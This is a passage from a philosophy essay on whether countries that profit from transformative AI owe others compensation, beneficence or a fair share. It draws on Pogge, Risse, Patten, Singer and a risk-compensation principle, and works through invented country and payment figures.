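# Sharing the gains and losses of transformative AI among countries: compensation or beneficence?

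## What countries might owe one another over AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economies about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. The main frontier states, meaning countries that host developers of the most advanced AI systems, are the United States and China. Most of the world's people live elsewhere. If transformative AI arrives, it may make the frontier states much richer. Some other countries may lose the export industries their growth depends on, and the gains may not reach the poorest. What the countries that gain would then owe the rest is a question of global justice, the part of political philosophy that deals with obligations across borders. One answer is compensation for harm. Another is beneficence, the duty to help those in need. A third kind of answer is that everyone has a claim to a fair share of the gains, whether or not they were harmed.

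### Transformative AI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, which in 2016 used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The foundation later found that most readers pictured something much smaller. It charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than any change the Black Death or the two world wars produced.

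Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines AI as transformative if growth in total-factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) rises by at least three to five times its historical average. It is an open question whether AI will meet this threshold soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030, and in the modest one AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. Ordinary trade and aid policy could probably cope with the winners and losers that a change of that size would still produce, but people who debate what countries owe one another assume a much larger change.

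AI progress in one country can help or harm people in others. Cheap AI services, or a medicine that AI helped to discover, may raise living standards far from where the developers work. But a company in a frontier state may replace bookkeeping it bought from abroad with software, so the exporting country sells less, or sells at a lower price relative to what it pays for imports (its terms of trade get worse). Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, summarise a model by Athey and Scott Morton in which AI can displace workers in AI-importing countries while monopolistic AI providers reduce what their money will buy. AI development can also put people in other countries in danger. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence.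 If developers elsewhere build machines far more intelligent than people, and these might destroy humanity, she shares that risk with everyone else.

### Compensation, beneficence and fair shares

Compensation is a payment owed because the payer, or rules the payer upholds, harmed the recipient or put the recipient at risk. A driver who backs into a parked car, for example, owes its owner the cost of the repair. Philosophers call this corrective justice, which the entry *Justice* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a relationship between a wrongdoer and a victim. It requires the wrongdoer to put the victim in the position she would have been in without the wrong. That position is the baseline against which one judges whether someone has been harmed. The baseline is much less obvious for a country's lost exports than for a dented car.

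The driver's debt does not depend on anyone's wealth. The owner can claim the cost of the repair even if she is richer than the driver, and even if she is richer than she deserves to be. The driver cannot pass the debt to a wealthy neighbour who would hardly notice the expense, because the person who did the damage owes it.

Beneficence is the duty to do good for others. It depends on their need and the helper's means, and requires no earlier wrong. The entry *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an influential set of conditions under which helping is a duty and not just a kindness. The other person must stand to lose something basic. The helper's action, alone or together with other people's, must be necessary to prevent the loss and likely to prevent it. The action must not expose the helper to significant risk, cost or burden,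 and the good it does must outweigh whatever burden remains. These conditions are easily met when a passer-by with a phone finds a stranger lying injured in the road, so the passer-by ought to call an ambulance despite having done nothing to cause the injury.

A fair-share view is any view on which countries or people have a claim of justice to part of AI's gains, whether or not anyone harmed them. Suppose two people spend a summer restoring an old boat, and one of them sells it and keeps all the money. The other has a complaint even if she is well off and needs no help. If keeping the money harms her, that is only because the joint work already entitled her to part of it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, apply this idea to AI, arguing that its developers draw on centuries of accumulated knowledge and on the present labour of miners, teachers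 and taxpayers around the world, and that those who contribute, even indirectly, should get something back. Other fair-share views do not rely on contribution. Some start, for instance, from the unfairness of letting a person's birthplace determine so much of her life.

Fair-share views belong to distributive justice, in which many claimants have a stake in the same goods and a standard such as equality, desert or need determines how much each should get. When the standard is need, a fair-share view may recommend the same transfer as beneficence, but the recipient has a right to it only under the fair-share view.

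Writers on global poverty use other names for the contrast between compensation and beneficence. A University of Oslo research project distinguishes a principle of contribution, under which the affluent must act because they helped cause severe need, from a principle of assistance, under which they must act because they can relieve it.

### Negative, positive and imperfect duties

A negative duty is a duty not to harm, and a positive duty is a duty to help or provide. Corvino (2019), in *Labour Commodification and Global Justice*, gives an example of a payment that comes from each. Compensating a person whose car you have crashed into comes from a negative duty, while paying a property tax that funds poor children's schooling and healthcare meets a positive one. A duty not to harm can require payment because compensation is what remains of the duty after somebody has broken it. Philosophers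 and lawyers disagree about whether the breach must involve intent or carelessness, or whether causing the loss is enough. The disagreement matters for AI because a company can ruin a foreign industry just by selling a better product.

Hardly anyone denies that people have negative duties not to harm others, but more people reject positive duties to help them. The philosopher Bernard Gert, for example, held that outside special roles such as a doctor's, morality requires people not to cause harm but only encourages them to help. This is one reason people debating global poverty put so much effort into the question of harm, because an argument based on harm might persuade those who reject any general duty to help.

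An imperfect duty leaves the helper some choice over whom to help, when and how much. John Stuart Mill's example in *Utilitarianism* was beneficence, which he thought we are bound to practise, but not towards any definite person or at any prescribed time. Kant held that people should help according to their means, and that nobody can say in the abstract exactly how far the duty goes.

An imperfect duty is still binding. Cullity points out in *Beneficence* (2007) that a person who could easily save your life has no discretion about whether to do it. The same applies to countries. A rich state under an imperfect duty may choose which of several poor countries to help, whether to send vaccines or cash, and whether to act this year or next, but it must help someone. If a country faces a disaster that only that rich state can easily avert, the state has very little choice left.

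### Three countries

An invented case helps to keep the answers apart.

| Country | People | Income per person | Position with regard to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | $100,000 | Hosts the leading developers; AI brings it $900 billion a year |
| B | 50 million | $6,000 | Exports office services and clothing; loses $300 a head ($15 billion) |
| C | 50 million | $800 | Barely touched |

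What does A owe to B and C? If the answer is compensation, A should look to B. Income that B used to earn has gone because of what A's companies built, whereas nothing much has happened to C, and where there is no loss there is nothing to make good. (All this sets aside the risk of catastrophe. If A's systems endanger everyone, the people of C are in the position of the girl in Azerbaijan, and may have a claim to compensation after all.)

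If A's obligation is one of beneficence, it should help C first, because C's people are much poorer than B's and the same sum of money will generally relieve more hardship there. B's loss matters only insofar as it leaves people in B needing help, and A would have the same reason to help them if B's income had always been that low. If the obligation is instead one of compensation, A should pay B first.

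A fair-share view would probably give something to both, in proportions that depend on the standard of fairness. It need not take away A's advantage. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may be due more than others, and that those who build a technology should earn a fair return on their effort and investment. They reject only an exclusive moral claim to the benefits.

B's case for compensation is also weaker than the table makes it look. Countries often lose export markets to better or cheaper competitors, and few people think compensation is owed for every such loss.

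### Why the ground matters

Even if everyone in A's parliament agrees that A should pay something, it is still worth settling why, because the reason for paying determines who may complain if A stops. On Mill's account, an injustice wrongs some assignable person, who has a right to what is due, whereas no one has such a right to another's beneficence. So if A owes B compensation and defaults, B can protest as the injured party and might reasonably go to a tribunal, since others may generally enforce duties of justice. If A has only a duty of beneficence and neglects it, anyone may criticise A, but C cannot easily say that A has withheld something belonging to C, because A might have met its duty by helping some other poor country.

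Gabriel and Kasirzadeh draw the line in a different place from Mill. They hold that every person has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their five arguments appeals to beneficence, on the principle that whoever can achieve something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. Mill anticipated positions like this, and replied that a moralist who gives mankind in general a right to all the good we can do has moved beneficence into the category of justice. That is a fair reply, but it leaves the substantive question open. Both sides can agree that A would act wrongly by giving nothing while people in C go hungry, but they disagree about whether the people of C could hold A to account for it.

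How much A owes B also depends on why A owes it. If A owes compensation, the amount depends on B's loss, so it would be the same whether AI had brought A $900 billion or $90 billion. If the duty is one of beneficence, the amount depends on B's need and A's means, so A owes more as it grows richer. On a fair-share view, the amount depends directly on the size of A's gain, because the gain is what should be divided.

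The basis of country A's duty to country B also determines when A may stop paying. A debt of compensation ends once A has made up for the loss. If B's office workers eventually find jobs as good as their old ones, A owes no further payments, even if B is still fairly poor. It is harder to say how long a duty of beneficence lasts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish claims with a cap from claims without one. A claim based on human rights to food, shelter or schooling ends when people have these things. Beneficence in their sense has no cap, since it can favour helping people who are not badly off, though the claim is stronger where need is acute. A claim to share in the proceeds of a joint undertaking would presumably last as long as the proceeds do.

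Policy writers can avoid these questions by using the term "benefit sharing", which covers any deliberate effort to widen other countries' access to AI's resources, services or profits. The term is useful in diplomacy because it fits a payment on any of the three grounds, so governments can sign the same text for different reasons. However, it does not help them decide how much to pay or whom.

### Claims of states and claims of persons

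If B has a claim, it might belong to the state or to the individuals who lost income. The state signed the trade agreements, collects less tax than before and has authority to decide how public money is spent. For individuals, the $300 a head is only an average over 50 million people. A clerk may have lost her whole salary, while a shopkeeper may be better off because AI does his accounts for almost nothing.

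The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats justice as fundamentally about what each individual is due, though it allows that we can also ask how institutions treat whole groups. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh likewise hold that the claim belongs to individuals. They count something as a material benefit only if an individual can actually enjoy it, not merely in theory. People may receive the benefit directly, as when they use a computer or the internet, or through an intermediary such as their government. If country A compensates people in country B through B's government, its obligation isn't met just because the money reaches B's treasury. If the treasury spends the money on a new ring road for the capital that doesn't benefit a clerk elsewhere in the country, then on this view A or B still owes her something.

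Paying the clerk directly, without going through B's government, also has problems. A must find out who lost what, and it takes over a decision that B's own citizens might want their government to make. A payment between states is far simpler to arrange. Within A, too, the $900 billion is not spread evenly among its 100 million people, and some of them may have lost their jobs to the same software.

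The contrast between B and C is also less clear when we consider individuals. Beneficence responds to the needs of particular people, and a seamstress in B who has lost her only income may be as poor as many people in C. She would then be a proper object of beneficence and, if her loss counts as a harm, also have a claim to compensation, though a national average would show neither.

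## The case for compensation: harmful rules and imposed risks

If country B has only lost customers to better software, its claim to payment is weak. There are stronger arguments for compensation that do not depend on lost customers. One is about the rules of the world economy, which countries like A largely write and countries like B and C have to live under. Another is about the risks that AI development imposes on people who never agreed to them.

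### Pogge's argument about world poverty

The argument about rules comes from the philosopher Thomas Pogge, who made it in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He argued that rich countries are in fact harming the poor, so that even people who recognise only negative duties should want to change things. The argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: Powerful states shape the rules of the world economy and impose them on everyone else.

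Premise 2: These rules foreseeably leave huge numbers of people in severe poverty.

Premise 3: A feasible alternative set of rules would avoid much of that poverty.

Premise 4: Those who uphold rules that do avoidable harm must reform them or compensate the victims.

Conclusion: Powerful states owe the world's poor reform or compensation.

Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, concentrates on rules because the effects of single acts are so hard to trace. He starts with people who pollute a river and poison the fish that others downstream live on. That is plainly harm, but few cases today are so simple. A bank that takes a bankrupt family's farm can blame the bankruptcy law and say that it would fail if it were more lenient than its competitors. A change of fashion in a rich country can put parents out of work in one poor country and create jobs in another, and nobody can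 trace these effects to particular shoppers. The clerk in B is in much the same position. Her employer lost a contract because a client abroad switched to software to keep up with its rivals, and the developer had never heard of either company. She would struggle to say who harmed her, but she may have a complaint about the rules they were all following.

Patents on medicines are one of Pogge's main examples. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must grant patents of at least twenty years on inventions, including medicines. Before this rule, countries such as India let local firms make cheap copies of drugs patented elsewhere. A company with a patent can charge far more than the drug costs to make, so some people who could have afforded a copy go without treatment and die. The governments that wrote the rule could foresee this. Pogge proposes instead to pay companies from public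 funds according to how much their drugs improve health, on condition that they sell the drugs at cost.

Pogge's other well-known examples are the resource privilege and the borrowing privilege. Governments and companies treat whoever controls a country as entitled to sell its oil and minerals and to borrow in its name, however they came to power. A general who takes over in a coup can sell the oil to rich countries the same week and use the money to pay his soldiers, and his successors inherit any debts he takes on. Pogge argues that these privileges make coups more attractive and help to keep the people of resource-rich countries poor.

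Ending severe poverty would cost little compared with the world economy. Pogge calculates that in 2001 an extra 0.9% of the world's income would have been enough to bring everyone up to the World Bank's line of $2 a day.

Pogge blames the governments and citizens of affluent countries, along with the ruling elites of most poor countries. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, objects to inferring citizens' responsibility from what their states do. He may be right, but the question here is what country A owes, and the state's responsibility is enough for that.

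### Risse's reply: the rules have helped the poor

In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, the philosopher Mathias Risse (2005) argues, contrary to Pogge, that the global order has greatly benefited the poor. He uses "the global order" to mean the system of sovereign states and the institutions that grew up around it, such as the United Nations, the World Bank and the WTO. We need a baseline to say that this order has harmed anyone, and Risse considers three.

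The poor are far better off than in the past. In 1820 about 75% of people lived on less than the equivalent of $1 a day, but when Risse wrote, slightly over 20% did. Between 1950 and 1999, average income in developing countries nearly tripled, and life expectancy there rose from 44 to 64 years.

We might instead ask how the poor would have fared if Europeans had never conquered other continents. Risse answers that nobody has any idea. Researchers can estimate how Poland would have developed outside the European Union by comparing it with similar countries, but they have no other world to compare ours with. Comparing our world with an imaginary state of nature in which everyone has a fair share of resources could show at most that things are not as they should be, not who is to blame.

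Risse also doubts that there would be much less oppression if the resource and borrowing privileges were limited to decent governments, so that only they could sell oil and raise loans. People seized power and oppressed their neighbours long before a global order rewarded them for it.

In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, his reply to Risse, Pogge says that he uses none of these baselines. He compares the position of the poor with what it would be under just rules, which for this purpose need only fulfil human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He then imagines a world with the same distribution of income as ours, whose inhabitants came into existence a moment ago. The powerful take 80% of everything, and the poor need another 1% to have secure access to food and other necessities. Surely the poor have a better claim to that 1% than the powerful, who would still have 79%. Anyone who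 agrees about the imaginary world but not about ours must think that our history makes the difference, and Pogge spends most of his reply trying to show that it doesn't.

Pogge's main example is American slavery in 1845. Even if slaves were by then a shrinking part of the population, better fed than before and whipped less often, their claim to be free would have been no weaker. Risse had anticipated a comparison with racial oppression in the United States, and answered that there one could identify a group of perpetrators who kept other members of the same society in an inferior status. Pogge replies that the politically influential elite of the affluent countries is also such a group, and that by Risse's own account there is now a single global society. He admits that no law singles out the poor as a class, but he does not think this matters much, because slavery would have been no more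 acceptable if anyone who defaulted on a debt could have become a slave.

Pogge has the stronger argument here, because people who are still poor, and whose poverty was easy to avoid, have a complaint even if poverty is falling. Still, Risse's figures are a reason for reformers to be careful about premise 3. If poverty fell faster under the present rules than ever before, some of those rules are presumably worth keeping. The two philosophers also disagree less than they seem to. Risse thinks the order needs reform, and Pogge thinks minor changes to a few important features would prevent most severe poverty. Finnin notes in *Dilemmas of the Institutional Thesis* that Risse even accepts that the order harms the poor in one sense, by failing to explore ways of helping developing countries build institutions.

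Transformative AI would probably sharpen the disagreement. On Risse's historical baseline, A has done nothing wrong if cheap AI services leave the people of C slightly better off than they were. Pogge thinks growing wealth at the top makes continuing poverty more of a scandal, because the poverty becomes easier to avoid. On his view, A's moral position would get worse as AI made it richer, even if nothing had changed in C.

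### Patten's dilemma

In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?* (2005), the political theorist Alan Patten asks what Pogge means by just rules and argues that neither available answer is satisfactory.

Just rules might treat countries even-handedly. Rich countries, for example, could not subsidise their farmers, and could not keep their tariffs while poor countries gave theirs up. Patten imagines that 18 million people a year die from poverty-related causes and that only 2 million would die under fair rules. The present rules would then cause 16 million deaths a year, and even a libertarian would find it hard to deny that this is harm. But Patten does not find the 16 million credible. Governments of rich democracies, which have had every advantage from the international rules, often neglect their own poorest citizens, and there is no reason to expect governments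 elsewhere to do better. A good deal of poverty would therefore remain under fair rules. If rich countries did not cause that poverty, Pogge has to say either that they need not do anything about it or that they have a duty to help after all.

Alternatively, just rules might be those that leave nobody needlessly below some minimum. Patten describes two countries, Rich and Poor, which trade without tariffs. Some people in Poor are destitute. If Poor could put up tariffs and Rich could not, nobody in either country would be destitute. On this account, Rich is harming Poor by insisting on equal treatment. But suppose the affluent citizens of Poor could also end the destitution by reforming their own country, and have not done so. The people of Rich could then fairly complain that they are being blamed for somebody else's failure.

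Patten also suspects that Pogge has merely relabelled a duty to help as a duty not to harm. On Pogge's account, a rich country harms a poor person if it could set up an institution that would relieve that person's poverty but doesn't. Anyone who thinks a duty to help asks too much of the rich will think the same of a duty not to impose rules that fail to help. Patten would prefer to admit openly that we have duties of assistance.

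According to the lecture slides *An Objection to Pogge*, Pogge accepts that his standard is about outcomes, since it holds that an order is unjust if it foreseeably reproduces avoidable human rights deficits on a massive scale. But he insists that the duty is still negative because the standard limits which rules anyone may impose.

This is at least partly right. A rich country that played no part in any shared rules would owe nothing under Pogge's principle, but under beneficence it would still have to help people in need. The difference hardly matters for world poverty, because nearly every rich country helps to uphold the rules of trade and finance. It could matter more for AI. Switzerland is richer per person than the United States or China but has far less influence over the rules for chips and models, so it would owe less under Pogge's principle than under beneficence. Patten's point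 about affluent people in poor countries is harder to answer. Pogge does hold ruling elites partly responsible, but then A presumably owes only part of the compensation, and Pogge's principle does not specify how much.

### The rules that shape AI

The argument fits some of the rules that matter for AI much better than others.

Intellectual property is the best fit, although patents do little to keep AI itself out of poor countries, because companies protect their most advanced models mainly by keeping them on their own servers. Patents matter more for the things that AI helps to discover. Suppose that A's companies use AI to find a cure for drug-resistant tuberculosis and charge $20,000 for a course of treatment. Patients in B would die because of a rule that A insists on. C would probably count as a least developed country, and the WTO has excused those countries from most of its intellectual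 property rules until 2034. But C has few drug factories, so it would have to buy copies of the drug from a country that the rules do bind. WTO rules let governments override a patent in certain cases, so the harm from the patent would depend partly on whether A pressured them not to.

All of Pogge's premises could be true in this example. AI may even help with premise 3. The usual defence of drug patents is that companies must recover the cost of research, and if AI makes research much cheaper, high prices become harder to defend. (Clinical trials would still be expensive.)

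Rules about data are a more doubtful case. Developers train their models on writing, pictures and records from all over the world, and whether they have to pay for them depends mostly on the law where they do the training. A novelist in B may get nothing for a book that helped to train a model. She may well have a complaint that she contributed something and got nothing back, but that is a fair-share argument. Losing a licence fee does not put many people into severe poverty. The parallel with the resource privilege would be closer if a dictator in C sold the population's medical records to a developer in A, and A's courts treated the sale as valid. Dictators would then have a new source of income, though it would have to be very large to do as much damage as oil.

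Export controls raise difficulties starting with premise 1. A baker imposes a rule on you if he stops every other baker from selling you bread, but not if he only refuses to sell you his own. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its restrictions also cover many chips that companies elsewhere make with American technology. To that extent it does more than refuse to sell its own goods. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips most of the world's countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. A rule like this would have applied directly to countries such as B and C, which are not military rivals of any country.

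China's proposed controls look more like the first baker's case. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft list that would restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters. Some exports would be banned outright. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in Chinese state media, the banned exports would include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they complied with the rules. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed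 at any particular country.

The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but AsiaOne reports that it does not cover access through application programming interfaces, which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. An accounting firm in B could therefore still pay to use a Chinese model that runs in China, though it might be unable to install it in its own office. The firm would then depend on a foreign supplier who could raise the price or end its access. This is a real disadvantage, but much less serious than the hunger and untreated disease that Pogge has in mind.

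Premise 3 is also a problem for any complaint about export controls. Governments defend the controls as a way to keep dangerous technology from people who would misuse it, and concerns about "misuse and abuse" appear in the headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. If the controls work, they also make people in B and C safer, so they are a poor example of a harmful rule. If their real purpose is to stay ahead of a rival, this defence fails. In either case, A could make exceptions for buyers who pose little danger, such as hospitals and universities in poor countries. If that were cheap and safe and A still refused, Pogge's complaint would have some force.

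Pogge's argument changes whom A should pay. If A owes compensation for lost exports, the money goes to B. But most people in B are well above any minimum that human rights require, even after losing $300 a year, whereas people in C live on an average of about $2.20 a day. So if A helps to uphold rules that keep people in severe poverty, it owes reform or compensation mainly to C. The seamstress in B who has lost her only income might also have a claim. The people of C would need to show only that they would be less poor under better rules, not that AI had made them poorer.

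### Payment for risk

The argument from risk does not depend on claims about poverty or trade. The village girl in Azerbaijan shares the risk from superintelligent AI whatever happens to her family's income. Bostrom and colleagues hold that fairness therefore entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. They extend the idea to other dangerous activities in a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by somebody else's activities. This matters most where victims would not be fully compensated afterwards, whether because they are dead, because the culprit has run out of money, or for some other reason.

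In the case of AI, at least everyone alive during the dangerous period has a claim, including a dentist in Zurich and A's own citizens. This is a far larger group than the one Pogge is concerned with. The principle is also rather cautious. Policymakers need only consider payment, and the argument for the principle is meant for people who already care about fairness.

Suppose no disaster happens and the girl lives to be ninety. It is not obvious that anyone has harmed her. Her life has gone as it would have without the risk, and she never worried about it because she had never heard of AI. Courts generally award damages for injuries, not near misses. But if a man plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger and the chamber is empty, the stranger has a serious complaint, even if he never finds out. It seems more natural to say that the man wronged the stranger than that he harmed him. Being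 wronged may be enough to support a claim to payment, because we object to the man staking someone else's life on his own bet.

Imposing a risk cannot be enough by itself to create a claim to compensation, since people put one another at small risks all the time and drivers don't compensate every pedestrian they pass. The legal theorist George Fletcher suggested that compensation depends on whether the risks are reciprocal. Drivers endanger one another to about the same degree, so none of them owes the others anything just for being on the road. But the girl does not endanger A's developers at all. Her claim is about as strong as such a claim can be if AI brings her village nothing, but it becomes weaker if AI brings cheap medicine and good teaching, because she then gets something in exchange for the risk.

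Payment is a poor substitute for consent. A surgeon who operates on someone without asking cannot put that right by paying the patient afterwards. People who accept dangerous jobs for higher wages can turn those jobs down, but nobody can turn down the risk from A's AI. If A had to ask all eight billion people, some would certainly refuse. Their governments might agree on their behalf. A treaty that settled both the safety rules and the payments would be much closer to consent than a sum A chose alone, though it would mean little to people whose governments do not represent them.

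The size of the risk matters as well. Someone might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying for a few weeks' pay but refuse a one-in-two chance for any amount of money. If A's developers are taking a risk that hardly anyone would accept for money, A ought to stop them, since offering the world more compensation would not make the risk permissible.

If a catastrophe kills everyone, there is nobody left to pay or be paid. After a smaller one there would be survivors, but the developer might be bankrupt and A in ruins. A could avoid this problem by paying in advance, so that the girl has the money whatever happens later, but it would have to find the money before AI has earned anything. If A waits until things have turned out well, the money is easy to find. But people who die in a disaster will have received nothing, and once the danger is over A has little reason except decency to keep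 its promise. The girl would be better off if A had signed a binding agreement beforehand.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle could discourage useful inventions. If a developer must pay for the risks it creates but gets no credit for benefits it cannot charge for, its incentives may be worse than if it could ignore both. Suppose a new system would earn its developer $50 billion, put other people at a risk worth $60 billion, and bring those people $100 billion in benefits, for instance from scientific discoveries that anyone can use. The world would be $90 billion better off. A developer that can ignore the effects on other people would go ahead, but one that has to pay $60 billion for the risk would lose $10 billion, so it would drop the project.

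A could solve this by subtracting the benefits from the bill, in which case the developer would owe nothing. But the benefits and the risks may reach different people. Only benefits to the girl herself should reduce her claim, so it should stay the same if the discoveries help patients in A and B but never reach her village. Alternatively, A could pay her out of general taxation and charge the developer nothing. This would not discourage useful inventions, but it would also not encourage developers to make their systems safer, as making them pay would.

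### How much to pay for a risk

Economists estimate the value people place on a risk from their choices about small dangers, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 1,000 workers each want $10,000 to accept an additional 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, the total is $10 million for one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life. This value rises with income because poorer people have more urgent uses for money and so generally accept less.

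Suppose the value is 100 times a person's annual income, and A's AI exposes everyone in the three countries to a 0.1% risk of death. A then owes each person a tenth of a year's income (0.001 × 100 = 0.1). If A instead divides the same total equally among all 200 million people, each gets $5,170, as the last column of the table shows.

| Country | Value of a statistical life | Payment per person, by income | Total, by income | Total, with equal payments |
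|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | $10,000 | $1,000 billion | $517 billion |
| B | $600,000 | $600 | $30 billion | $258.5 billion |
| C | $80,000 | $80 | $4 billion | $258.5 billion |

If payments depend on income, the poorest people get the least for the same danger, which is a strange result for a principle that started with the case of a village girl. About 97% of the money goes to A's own citizens. B and C together receive $34 billion, less than 4% of A's gains from AI in a single year.

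The best argument for equal payments is that income-based values are meant for deciding how much of people's own money a government should spend on their safety. If people in C would rather have a clinic than an expensive crash barrier, C's government should build the clinic. But here A is spending nothing on C's behalf. It is putting people in C at risk for its own profit, and their being poor and willing to settle for $80 is no reason for A to pay them less. If it were, developers would save money by moving their most dangerous work to the poorest places. The reasoning behind the Risk Compensation Principle also supports equal payments, because everyone is entitled to a share of the benefits commensurate with the risk they bear, and here everyone bears the same risk.

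However, an equal payment probably contains some redistribution as well as compensation. Compensation is supposed to leave people no worse off, and $80 would do that for people in C by their own valuation. The equal payment of $5,170 is more than six years' income for them, and many would happily take the risk for it. This does not make equal payment wrong, but its defenders need an argument about fairness and cannot rely on the idea of making good a loss.

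Even if A accepts equal payments, it still has to decide how large they should be. Paying everyone in B and C $600, the amount people in B would get if payments were based on income, would cost A $60 billion. Paying them $5,170 each would cost $517 billion. If A valued their lives as it values those of its own citizens, it would pay them $10,000 each, for a total of $1,000 billion, which is more than a year's gain from AI. The 0.1% risk is also invented, and all of these figures are proportional to it, so A would owe ten times as much if the true risk were 1%. If the risk recurred every year, A would owe the payments every year.

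### Nuclear and vaccine schemes

Governments already run compensation schemes for some dangerous activities. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what such schemes might offer people injured by AI from another country. The law currently gives these people little help. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient has a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether she has one against the American developer. She may also be unable to prove that anyone was careless, because so many companies contributed to the system and nobody can see clearly how it reached its answer.

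The international agreements on nuclear power deal with this problem by making the operator of a power station liable for an accident even if the operator was not careless (strict liability). They channel all claims to the operator, so victims do not have to find out which supplier made the faulty part. The operator must carry insurance up to a fixed limit, and governments may cover some of the loss beyond it. Tran treats strict liability, channelling and shared funds as principles that might carry over to AI. It is less obvious who the operator is with AI, though, because it could be the company that trained the model or the one that put it to use.

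Vaccine schemes go further and don't require a lawsuit. People seriously injured by a vaccine apply to a fund, which pays them regardless of fault. The schemes use public money because vaccinated people protect others as well as themselves, so it seems unfair to leave the few who are injured to bear their losses alone. Tran doubts that this reasoning extends to AI, because much of AI does not clearly provide such a public good and taxpayers might end up insuring private companies against the consequences of their own products. This would be a fair objection to a fund that taxpayers in B and C had to support, but it is much weaker if the money comes from developers or from A.

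Both kinds of scheme rely on only a few people being injured at any one time, so that everyone else can compensate them. Tran, following the political scientist Louis Pauly, sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurance works best for simple risks with identifiable victims and losses that are easy to measure. A nuclear accident may require the state's help. Global financial crises and environmental decline are harder still to deal with. An AI catastrophe would be too, and it could exceed the resources of any single country. An insurer also cannot set a sensible premium when nobody knows how likely the event is or how bad it would be.

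The vaccine schemes also show how hard it is to avoid basing payments on income. When the COVAX programme supplied Covid-19 vaccines to 92 poorer countries, it included a fund for people who suffered serious side effects. The fund based its payments on income per person in the victim's country, so a family in a very poor country received less for a death than a family in a less poor one. Neither the nuclear agreements nor the vaccine funds pay for exposure to risk alone. If AI put the girl in Azerbaijan in danger but she was not hurt, a scheme on either model would pay her nothing.

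## The case for beneficence: need and the ability to help

A may have a duty of beneficence to help the people of C whatever made them poor, whereas compensation is owed only if there is a link between the payer and the person who is worse off, such as a harmful rule or an imposed risk.

### Singer's argument

The best-known argument for such a duty is in Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer wrote it in November 1971, after poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people from East Bengal into destitute refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and donors had given about £65 million in total. Britain had given more than most countries, but its aid came to less than £15 million, while its share of the unrecoverable cost of developing the supersonic airliner Concorde was already over £275 million.

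In outline, Singer argues:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in affluent countries can prevent a great deal of this suffering without such a sacrifice.
4. So they ought to do it, and they act wrongly if they don't.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Singer illustrates with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. The principle requires us only to prevent what is bad, not to promote what is good.

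This is the strong version. The moderate version requires us to prevent only what is very bad, and only if we need not sacrifice anything morally significant. Suppose a couple could pay for medicine that would save a child's life abroad. If paying meant putting off buying a new car, both versions would require them to pay. If it meant stopping their daughter's music lessons, the moderate version might excuse them, since her education matters morally, but the strong version would not, because music lessons matter less than a life. Singer thinks the strong version is correct. He offers the moderate one to show that even a principle hardly anyone would deny requires a great change in how affluent people live.

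Neither version makes an exception for distance. We may know better how to help a neighbour, but relief organisations could already direct aid to Bengal almost as well as to the next street. Nor does it matter how many other people could help. If everyone in a donor's position gave £5, the refugees would have enough, but Singer replies that this excuses the donor from giving more only if the others really do give £5. They won't, so a second £5 from the donor would still prevent suffering.

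Bernard Gert rejected any general duty to help. This view implies that a man who watches the child drown falls short of an ideal but breaks no moral requirement, which is hard to believe. Even John Rawls and Thomas Nagel, who thought the full demands of justice apply only within a state, accepted some duty to help the destitute abroad.

### From individuals to states and firms

A government that helps foreigners spends its taxpayers' money, whereas the man at the pond muddies his own clothes. A pension fund manager who gave the pensioners' savings to famine relief would be stealing, however good the cause. If a government is in the same position, it may help foreigners only when its citizens agree or stand to gain.

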